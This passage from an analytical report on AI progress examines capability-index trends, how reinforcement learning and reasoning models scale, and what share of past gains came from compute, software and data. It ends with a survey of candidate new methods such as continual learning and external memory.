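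Some evidence also suggests that progress had already sped up before o1. Among models without reasoning, Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 had a year earlier. Over the next twelve months, the best score without reasoning rose by 11 points, to GPT-4.5's 137.6. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. Excluding GPT-4.5, which used far more pretraining compute than its predecessors, the pace in the second year was still about 10 points a year. Compared with that pace, reasoning models raised the rate of progress by about 40%, rather than more than doubling it as the 6-point average implies.

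GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. If the true score was near the bottom of that range, scores rose during the first year rather than staying flat. Later models without reasoning may also have learned from the output of reasoning models that their developers had not yet released.

The break in 2024 also came from OpenAI's models alone, as nostalgebraist notes. That is more consistent with a method that OpenAI scaled first than with a change across the whole industry.

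### Straight lines or curves

Two straight lines joined at a break imply steady progress after it, but a curve could fit the same data and imply that progress will keep accelerating. Epoch AI's first analysis compared the joined lines only with a single straight line. The joined lines scored better in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets on one standard criterion and in about 80% on a stricter one.

In Epoch AI's April 2026 study, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Epoch AI also tried five curves that can bend upwards: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. The hyperbola would reach infinity on a particular date.

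Because several of these curves came close to the separate lines, the study is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about whether it will continue at a constant rate. If reasoning caused a single change of slope, another acceleration would probably need another cause, whereas the next method may just be part of the existing trend if progress follows a smooth upward curve.

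METR's time horizons also sped up around the same time. Epoch AI found that they began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The two measures roughly agree on the new pace too. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 130 days. But this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures are biased towards programming.

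### The larger jump expected in 2025

OpenAI said in April 2025 that RL followed the same pattern as pretraining, "more compute = better performance". It said it had increased both training compute and thinking time another tenfold for o3 and still saw clear gains. RL still used little enough compute that several more tenfold increases looked affordable, so some forecasters expected unusually fast progress that year.

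Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought it plausible that much larger RL runs would bring the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that month that progress was somewhat faster than before but involved no very large jumps. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days historically.

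He also suspected that the faster pace might reflect a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3. METR's figures at the time supported him. From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon rose from 91 to 137 minutes in 113 days, a doubling time of 192 days. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes. The doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.5 was 134 days, so the pace had not fallen back. But the estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, with an interval from under two hours to about twenty hours.

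Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He thought steady progress with known methods would be too slow, so most ways of getting there before 2028 now required a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. METR's later estimate of 3.5 months per doubling suggests he was right that there was no jump in 2025 but too pessimistic about the pace that followed.

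### The reception of GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". Many people disagreed. The forecaster Peter Wildeford called it "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people" in his newsletter post *GPT-5* (2025). He wrote that o1 and o3 had shocked observers, but that most other releases since GPT-4 had been incremental. A commenter on Greenblatt's post said the modest update had led many people to expect AGI later.

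Both descriptions are defensible on the ECI. GPT-5 scored 150, only 3 points more than o3 had four months earlier, but 24 more than GPT-4. By comparison, GPT-4 had scored about 7 points more than GPT-3.5. Users who had followed every release saw a small improvement, while free ChatGPT users, many of whom had never tried a reasoning model, saw the gains from several releases at once. GPT-5's score was almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line for that date, so it was not a sign of slowing.

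Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model. Doing the same with GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments on an expensive model and more high-quality training data. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. Disappointment with GPT-5 was therefore poor evidence about how much larger training runs would help, though the difficulty of scaling post-training is a real limit.

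### What another tenfold increase costs

Toby Ord has made the most detailed case that reasoning models will run into diminishing returns. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared the slopes of OpenAI's two charts for o1. Raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute to answer questions. He read the other chart as showing that the same gain from RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much training compute.

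A second essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, explains why models might learn so slowly from RL. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. With RL, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. At a loss of 0.9, a base model has about 1.3 bits to learn from each token of OpenAI's test code, or 13,000 bits from 10,000 tokens, while an RL attempt of the same length gives it at most one bit. This comparison exaggerates the difference in value, since many of the bits in ordinary text concern details that no user needs, while the one bit from RL concerns success at the task.

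RL could still improve quickly while it used a small share of a developer's compute. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that raises it to 1,100, more than five times the previous total.

Estimates differ on how much further companies could cheaply scale up RL in 2025. In notes to its data, Epoch AI puts the RL compute for o3 at about 10% of its pretraining compute. Redwood Research guessed that o3's RL used about as much computer time as GPT-4's pretraining, partly because RL uses chips less efficiently, and that companies could afford about 30 times more. It expected performance to keep rising with the logarithm of RL compute for at least another two or three tenfold increases, but said that progress might slow once RL used all the compute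 available.

Two comparisons suggest what a tenfold increase in RL buys:

- From o1 to o3, OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute, and the score rose by 4.4 points.
- From Grok 3 to Grok 4, the developer xAI kept the same pretraining and increased RL about tenfold, by Epoch AI's reading of a slide from the launch. The score rose by 7.8 points, to roughly the level of o3.

Both gains include better algorithms and data, so RL compute alone probably added less. A developer whose RL already uses most of its compute can scale RL further only about as fast as its total compute grows. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years. A gain of 4 to 8 points over that period is about 2 to 3 points a year, far below the trend of 14.

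This supports Ord's conclusion about RL compute, but it does not mean that progress with reasoning models must fall to 3 points a year, because developers can also improve the algorithm, the base model and the training tasks. In May 2025, Redwood Research thought that the supply of useful RL environments (tasks whose results can be graded) was a tighter limit than compute. Companies were quickly building more of them. If people have to write each environment, RL will scale more slowly, but models may be able to generate many of them.

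### Paying for longer thinking

Ord also argues that much of the benefit of RL comes from letting models think for longer. In models that could run with different amounts of thinking, he found that longer chains of thought accounted for most of the improvement over earlier models. If gains depend on ever longer chains, the price of the best answers will keep rising.

OpenAI's "pro" versions, which give a model extra time to reason, offer a rough check on whether extra thinking is becoming less useful. In Epoch AI's data, the pro version scored higher than the ordinary one by 0.5 points for o3, 0.3 for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Each difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but together they give no sign of a decline. The gains are also small. At the current trend, the best ordinary model improves by 3 points in about eleven weeks, so a user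 who is willing to wait gets the same improvement without paying for the extra thinking.

The cost of a given level of ability has not been rising either. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in March 2026, scored 149.3, less than a point below GPT-5's score seven months earlier. Developers seem able to train smaller models to capture much of the benefit of long thinking or larger size. Ord's concern therefore applies mainly to the best performance available at any moment.

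### Ceilings in RL training

OpenAI's straight lines could also be the middle of a curve that later flattens. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They found that a model's pass rate on unseen problems followed an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

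Here *R*₀ is the pass rate before RL, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is RL compute, *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose *R*₀ is 30%, *A* is 60% and *B* is 1. As compute grows from a tenth of *C*mid to *C*mid and then to ten times *C*mid, the pass rate rises from 33% to 45% to 57%. These two tenfold increases each add 12 points, so the curve looks like a straight line on a log scale of compute, but the next tenfold increase adds only 2.

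The researchers accurately predicted the rest of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early results, so the S-curve was useful for forecasting as well as description. The curve implies that a developer who keeps using one recipe will eventually gain almost nothing from more compute.

But the ceiling depended on the training recipe and the model, so it was not a limit on RL in general. Some changes to training, such as how updates were averaged, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Using a larger model or allowing longer reasoning raised the ceiling. The experiments also used a fixed set of problems, mostly mathematics, whereas a developer can add harder ones. The log-linear gains that Microsoft AI reported in 2026 are compatible with an S-curve whose ceiling is further away.

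### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

Gains from RL would be most limited if it could only make a model use abilities it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained by RL did better than their base models with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning.

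Suppose, for example, that a test has 80 ordinary problems and 20 hard ones. The base model solves an ordinary problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 1%. RL raises the success rate on ordinary problems to 90% but cuts the rate on hard ones to 0.01% because it narrows the range of approaches the model tries.

| Attempts per problem | Base model solves | RL model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
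| 256 | 98 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

The RL model is far more useful, because users don't want to search through 256 answers for the right one, but it can solve fewer problems in total. If RL generally works this way, its gains should stop when a model reliably does everything its base model could do occasionally.

Other researchers questioned both the measure and the training. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as correct only if its reasoning was also correct, and the base model's advantage at many attempts disappeared. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a wide range of tasks for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than in most academic experiments. On some tasks, the trained model regularly succeeded where the starting model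 had failed every attempt. But the starting model had already been trained on R1's solutions, so it was not an ordinary base model.

A reader of Redwood Research's post pointed to the success of RL before language models. Game-playing programs learned Go by RL without seeing any human games, so they can't have been drawing out knowledge from pretraining. But a program that plays against itself wins about half its games from the start, so it always has successes to learn from, whereas a language model that fails every attempt at a hard problem has none. Developers can get around this by training the model on easier problems first, which may let it solve the hard ones later.

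The distinction between adding an ability and drawing out an existing one also becomes less clear when success is very rare. If RL raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in two, the base model technically had the ability, but no user could have benefited from it. The gap can be even larger on long tasks. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 80% of the time completes the whole task about once in five billion attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time.

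Results from 2026 count against a low ceiling. Ivanov found that, among open reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 ECI points a year between January 2025 and July 2026. If RL had only been using up a fixed stock of abilities, the rise should have slowed, but a straight line fitted the scores well. Some of the rise may have come from training on the output of stronger models, which Yue and colleagues agree can add new abilities.

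### The trend in November 2026

Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models, fitted to data from September 2026, projected a best score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Ivanov reports that Epoch AI's estimate of the trend had risen from 14 to 16.6 points a year by the end of November. If progress had followed the trend line for models without reasoning, the best score would have been about 146, roughly what o4-mini scored in April 2025.

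One score at the top of the expected range is weak evidence of a new acceleration. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores as it adds benchmarks, and it changed its statistical method during the year (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Small differences between scores published at different times may therefore mean nothing. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

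Results through the end of 2025 are the best evidence of what reasoning can do without much help from pretraining. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, OpenAI's best score rose by 18 points in 15 months, or almost 15 points a year, while the loss of its base models hardly changed. Pretraining then began to improve faster, so the gains of 2026 don't show how well RL scales by itself. RL may have kept yielding as much as before, or its returns may have fallen while better base models made up the difference. To separate the two, a developer would have to publish a series of models that share one base model and differ only in the amount of RL.

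## How much past progress came from new methods

Reasoning models show that a new method can bring a large gain, but developers were also adding compute and improving their data while they built them. A long wait for the next method would slow progress if new methods drove most of the earlier gains, but progress could continue for some time without one if compute and data contributed more. Researchers have tried to separate these causes, mostly for pretraining, and have reached quite different answers.

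### Dividing the credit

Researchers usually divide progress between compute and software, which covers everything else that improves a trained model, including algorithms and data. They measure software progress by the compute efficiency gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given result. Multiplying a training run's compute by this gain gives its effective compute, the amount the same result would have required with the old software.

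Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented figures. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The scaling law for its 2025 software implies that matching the 2026 model would have taken 10^26 operations, so effective compute has grown tenfold. Actual compute tripled, and better software contributed the remaining factor of 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3. Because these factors multiply, researchers divide the credit by comparing their logarithms, which gives 48% to compute and 52% to software.

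Davidson then supposes that the company also trains a model with its 2026 software but only 10^25 operations. The 2025 software would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match it, so the gain is 2.5 at this scale rather than 3.3, which makes the new software a scale-dependent improvement. About 12% of the year's progress came from using better software in a larger run, and the company would have missed that part if it had changed only one of them. Counting that part as software progress makes algorithms look more productive than they would have been with a fixed amount of compute. The distortion can be very large over a decade, but Davidson thinks it is small when a company measures its software every few months, because its training runs grow little in that time.

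The best-known long-run estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of published language models and found that software became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compute grew by a factor of roughly 10 million over a similar period. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 62% of the combined gain and software for about 38%.

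### How fast software improves

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter compares four studies of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Ho and colleagues wrote two of them, in 2024 and December 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker wrote another, and Scher wrote the fourth, both in 2025.

| Study | Compute efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
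| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 200 |

Scher's range is an 80% interval around an overall guess of 20-fold, while the others are 95% intervals. Even within one study, the estimate depends heavily on the method. In 2025, Ho and colleagues got sixfold from their main statistical model, 20-fold from a different regression, and about tenfold from comparing models directly.

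The highest estimates tend to come from comparing models that reached the same level of capability and calculating how fast training compute fell from the earlier models to the later ones. This method needs few assumptions, but there are usually only a handful of models to compare. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a monthly trend would imply an efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 240 million-fold, per year, but the gap mostly reflects a difference between OpenAI and xAI rather than a month of progress.

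Catch-up estimates can also include distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Analysts normally leave the teacher's compute out of these estimates. Distillation lets developers reach an existing level of capability with much less compute, but it doesn't by itself let the leading developer go further with the same compute. The highest catch-up figures are therefore probably too high for judging whether new methods will keep the best models improving.

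Statistical models, which fit one formula to compute, capability and release date, have a different weakness. They often assume that every company has equally good software at any given time. Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that the true rate of software progress might be as much as nine times slower than one of these studies estimated.

Epoch AI's essay also gives a simple comparison that avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Comparing it with other GPT models suggests a gain of two- to fivefold per year. The essay's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of two- to 50-fold. This guess includes post-training, which the four studies capture poorly because developers publish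 little about it.

A tenfold annual gain in software efficiency would be very surprising if it came only from new algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its software would be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs. Either a few inventions became much more valuable as training runs grew, or much of the improvement came from data.

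### Two inventions and many small improvements

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much individual inventions contributed. They trained a small, 3.6-million-parameter transformer with modern components, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | What changed | Compute efficiency gain |
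|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps values inside the network in a workable range | Applied before each attention step, not after it | 1.87 |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | AdamW instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Position encoding, which gives the model the order of the tokens | Rotary instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function, a formula applied inside the network | SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
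| Learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are | Several common choices | Under 1.05 |

Even these modest figures overstate what the improvements achieved together. When the researchers reversed four of them at once, to approximate a transformer from 2017, they found a combined gain of only 1.33-fold, while multiplying the separate results had predicted 3.55-fold. They suggest that an old part may work worse in a modern design than in its original one, just as a Model T engine would perform badly in a modern car.

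By contrast, the gain from the transformer itself grew with scale. Before 2017, the standard design for language models was the LSTM, a network that reads text in order and carries a summary forward from each token to the next. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

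The gap widened because the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. A transformer's reducible loss fell in proportion to *C*^−0.093, where *C* is compute, and an LSTM's fell in proportion to *C*^−0.067. Each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute more than doubles its advantage, measured as the multiple of that compute an LSTM would need to match it, even with no new methods. The 2017-style transformer had an exponent of −0.089, so the small improvements made since then hardly changed the exponent.

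The other scale-dependent improvement was better advice about how to use compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with their Chinchilla work, which implies that model size and text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction reduced the compute needed 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. By the same formula, the reduction at 10^24 operations would be about 18-fold.

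They then extrapolated their results to 2023 and divided the total gain since the LSTM.

| Source | Compute efficiency gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements included | 2.6 | 12% |
| **Total** | **3,360** | **100%** |

Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, account for about 2-fold of the last category, a figure the researchers took from other papers. The researchers' total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues, and better data could account for much of the difference.

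### How far the LSTM comparison can go

This division depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest LSTMs used around 10^17 operations, about a hundred thousand times less than a notable model in 2023. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to match at 10^16 operations. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than these did. In the researchers' sensitivity tests, the two large changes still account for most of the gain, but the exact share of 88% deserves little confidence.

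The comparison with an LSTM can also mislead readers about how fast software is improving now. Suppose developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts transformer on ever larger computers. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% per year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at about 2-fold. A forecaster using the LSTM comparison could therefore extrapolate rapid algorithmic progress from a period with no new methods.

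Scale dependence also makes the next method harder to recognise. An invention that saves a lot of compute in a very large run might save almost none in a small test, or even do worse than the old method. The opposite also happens. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers therefore need a lot of compute to find out whether a method works, not just to benefit from it.

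### Recipes against data

Patel and Han tested different datasets, unlike Gundlach and colleagues, and attributed a 12-fold gain to newer data and a 3.7-fold gain to newer recipes. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model, and included improvements to the architecture, optimiser and training settings. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later datasets drew on much larger samples of the web. For one of these, UltraFineWeb, researchers trained a classifier to predict which pages would most improve a model.

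Patel and Han could not compare the models' losses fairly because the models were trained on different kinds of text, so they compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. These scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated the training with different random starting points.

Patel and Han found that the gains from better recipes and better data, measured at 10^19 operations, were mostly independent. Separate additive effects for recipe and dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the benefit of a better recipe did not depend much on the dataset. Multiplied together, the two gains come to about 44-fold over six years, or just under 2-fold per year. Data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

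Patel and Han's estimate of a twofold annual gain is lower than all four central estimates in Epoch AI's comparison. They studied only the period after the transformer was invented, used only published recipes, trained small models and left out RL. Leading companies probably improved faster, since their private data and methods may be better than public ones. But the low estimate also fits the finding that most inventions since 2017 save little compute in small models.

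There is some support for Patel and Han's doubt that careful data selection helps large models as much as it helps small ones. In a study cited by Gundlach and colleagues, most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, in training runs of 10^20 to 10^22 operations. The study's own dataset did better, with a claimed tenfold gain. The size of the gain from data at the frontier is therefore uncertain, and the 12-fold figure could be too high for today's largest models.

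Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on algorithms was unimportant. Many inventions were useful because they let developers use more compute. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long. A change that prevents these problems may save no operations in a small test but make a much larger run possible. FlashAttention, for example, reduces time and energy use without reducing the number of operations, so it shows no gain on a measure of compute efficiency. Some of the progress credited to compute therefore also depended on algorithms.

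### What Anthropic's models add

Anthropic's models offer more recent evidence. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the growth in model capabilities over the past few years had come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some of those advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any training run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research.

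backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic clarified on X that its figure includes RL. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He thought Opus 5.5 probably had too. The disclosure therefore shows that some record-setting models were cheaper to train than outsiders expected, but not that Anthropic's very best model was.

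If Anthropic's training runs grew little, Gundlach and colleagues' explanation would not account for its recent progress, because the transformer's advantage increases only when developers use more compute. Epoch AI's essay argues that capabilities across the industry had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data was the more likely cause. Kaplan's statement is consistent with this, but it does not show how much of Anthropic's progress came from better text, new RL tasks, new algorithms or small refinements. To estimate the contribution of each, Anthropic would have to publish the compute used for each model and train models with some older recipes for comparison.

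Anthropic also still needs a lot of compute. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold per year.

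Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes a simple model of how this spending might produce better software. It assumes that the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so quadrupling research compute with the same labour makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain, but the model shows how research compute can speed up progress without being counted in the training compute of any finished AI system. An analyst who looked only at final training runs would credit all of the gain to algorithms.

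### Whether software gains have a ceiling

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that much of what people count as algorithmic progress is optimisation, which is limited because it only removes waste from a process that already works. For example, if a program keeps a chip busy 40% of the time, better engineering can make it at most 2.5 times faster. On this view, forecasters should not assume that past efficiency gains will continue indefinitely, because engineers can remove the same waste only once.

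The small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured somewhat support this argument. Each saved less than half the compute, and together they saved much less than their separate results implied. Curating a fixed collection of text must also bring diminishing returns, since it contains a limited amount of bad text to remove.

There are good reasons to doubt that progress from new methods is close to a ceiling. Nobody knows how much compute an ideal learning algorithm would need, so we cannot tell from past optimisations how much waste remains. Besides removing waste, some methods make larger training runs possible, and the value of those methods depends on how much compute developers can buy. The supply of data need not be fixed either, because models can generate new text and tasks, although there is limited public evidence on how well this works at the frontier.

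The transformer is harder to fit into Byrnes's account. Its advantage over the LSTM kept growing, with no sign of levelling off, across the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Kaplan's statement also suggests that software gains were still large in 2026. Progress could still reach a limit later, but Byrnes's argument is a better reason to avoid extrapolating for decades than to expect a slowdown soon.

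### What usually kept progress going

More compute was probably the largest single source of progress from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that among inventions, the transformer mattered far more than the many smaller ones, but its full benefit took years to arrive. By their estimate, it was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of training runs in 2017, and 352 times as efficient by 2023, even for developers who balanced model size and data badly. Most large gains from a new method may therefore look like gains from scaling an old one for several years.

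Better data probably contributed more to progress after 2019 than new training methods did, though the only direct comparison used small models. Gains from better data are easy to overlook because they have no obvious starting date. Thousands of decisions about which web pages to keep in the training data can add up to a large gain, even if a company wouldn't announce any of them as a breakthrough.

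Reasoning is the best recent example of a single new method. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gave a tenfold compute efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks, though they also cost more to run. That gain equals one year of ordinary software progress at the essay's best estimate of tenfold per year, or about 15 months at sixfold per year. A developer that missed reasoning could therefore, in principle, make up the difference through other improvements in little more than a year.

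The history of AI only partly supports the idea that progress depends on a new method arriving whenever an old one weakens. Large inventions have been rare, and between them developers have made rapid progress by adding compute, improving data and refining existing methods. The history gives less support to the idea that a new method will replace growth in compute. The transformer became so valuable partly because developers could keep training larger models, and they would have gained much less from it with the computers of 2017.

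## Candidates for the next method

A new method would be most valuable if it gave models an ability that developers cannot get by adding compute and data to existing methods. Several well-known researchers think large language models lack such an ability, and some have started companies to develop it. They disagree about what is missing. Some want models to keep learning after release, some want them to learn from far fewer examples, and some want them to predict what will happen in the physical world. Others want to replace the transformer or combine it with symbolic reasoning.

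Investors have put large sums into a few of these companies. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported a first round of $1.03 billion for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), the Paris company of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. IBM reports another $1 billion for World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and French Tech Journal lists AMD's purchase of the company. The journal also lists $220 million for General Intuition, another builder of world models. Adaption Labs, which wants AI systems that need less computing power, raised $50 million, according to Kahn's *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (2026).

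These five sums come to about $9.3 billion, somewhat less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Learning after release

A language model's parameters usually stop changing when its developer releases it. The model can use new information in its prompt, but it loses that information when the conversation ends. With continual learning, a model would keep learning during use and retain what it had already learned.

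Continued training, the obvious approach, tends to overwrite a model's old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter, *w*. If training on one task sets *w* to 2 and training on a second moves it to 5, the model now fails the first task. A large network has room for both skills, but training on the second task alone does nothing to protect the first skill. Developers can prevent forgetting by mixing old data with the new, but each update then starts to resemble a full training run.

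Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, thinks the whole approach needs replacing. He and his former student Khurram Javed left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in Toronto. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient". He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations will always need updating. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind their continual backpropagation algorithm.

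Dohare, Sutton and colleagues described that algorithm in *Nature* in 2024. It adds three steps to ordinary training:

1. For each unit in the network, the software keeps a running estimate of usefulness, based on how strongly the unit responds and how much later units depend on it.
2. At intervals, the software selects a very small share of the least useful units, leaving out any that it created recently.
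3. It gives those units new random incoming connections and sets their outgoing connections to zero, so the change does not disturb the network's output at first.

Researchers trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of image apart. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th because the networks had gradually lost the ability to learn. Continual backpropagation prevented this decline.

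However, losing the ability to learn is a different problem from forgetting. A network could learn its 2,000th task perfectly and remember nothing of the first 1,999. Sutton's claim about forgetting therefore goes well beyond what this experiment showed. The experiment also used networks far smaller than a language model.

Continual backpropagation is one part of Sutton's larger plan to build an agent that invents its own concepts, sets itself problems based on them, learns to solve those problems, and uses the results to plan. He says that some of these steps still depend on reliable continual learning, and that for others there are many ideas but no specific proposal.

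Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton would already have shown that forgetting can be prevented if a much smaller network, with billions of parameters, learned hundreds of tasks in sequence without storing old data and still did the early ones as well as before.

### Memory outside the model

Many developers avoid forgetting by leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Their agents save notes, past attempts or reusable instructions as text, and software puts the relevant ones into the prompt for the next task.

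*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this helps. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers this needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

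A strong model might score well without learning anything, so the researchers also ran each system on every question with no memory of the others. They measured the gain from experience as:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

| Model | Memory | Gain | Cost per run |
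|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the prompt | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the prompt | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
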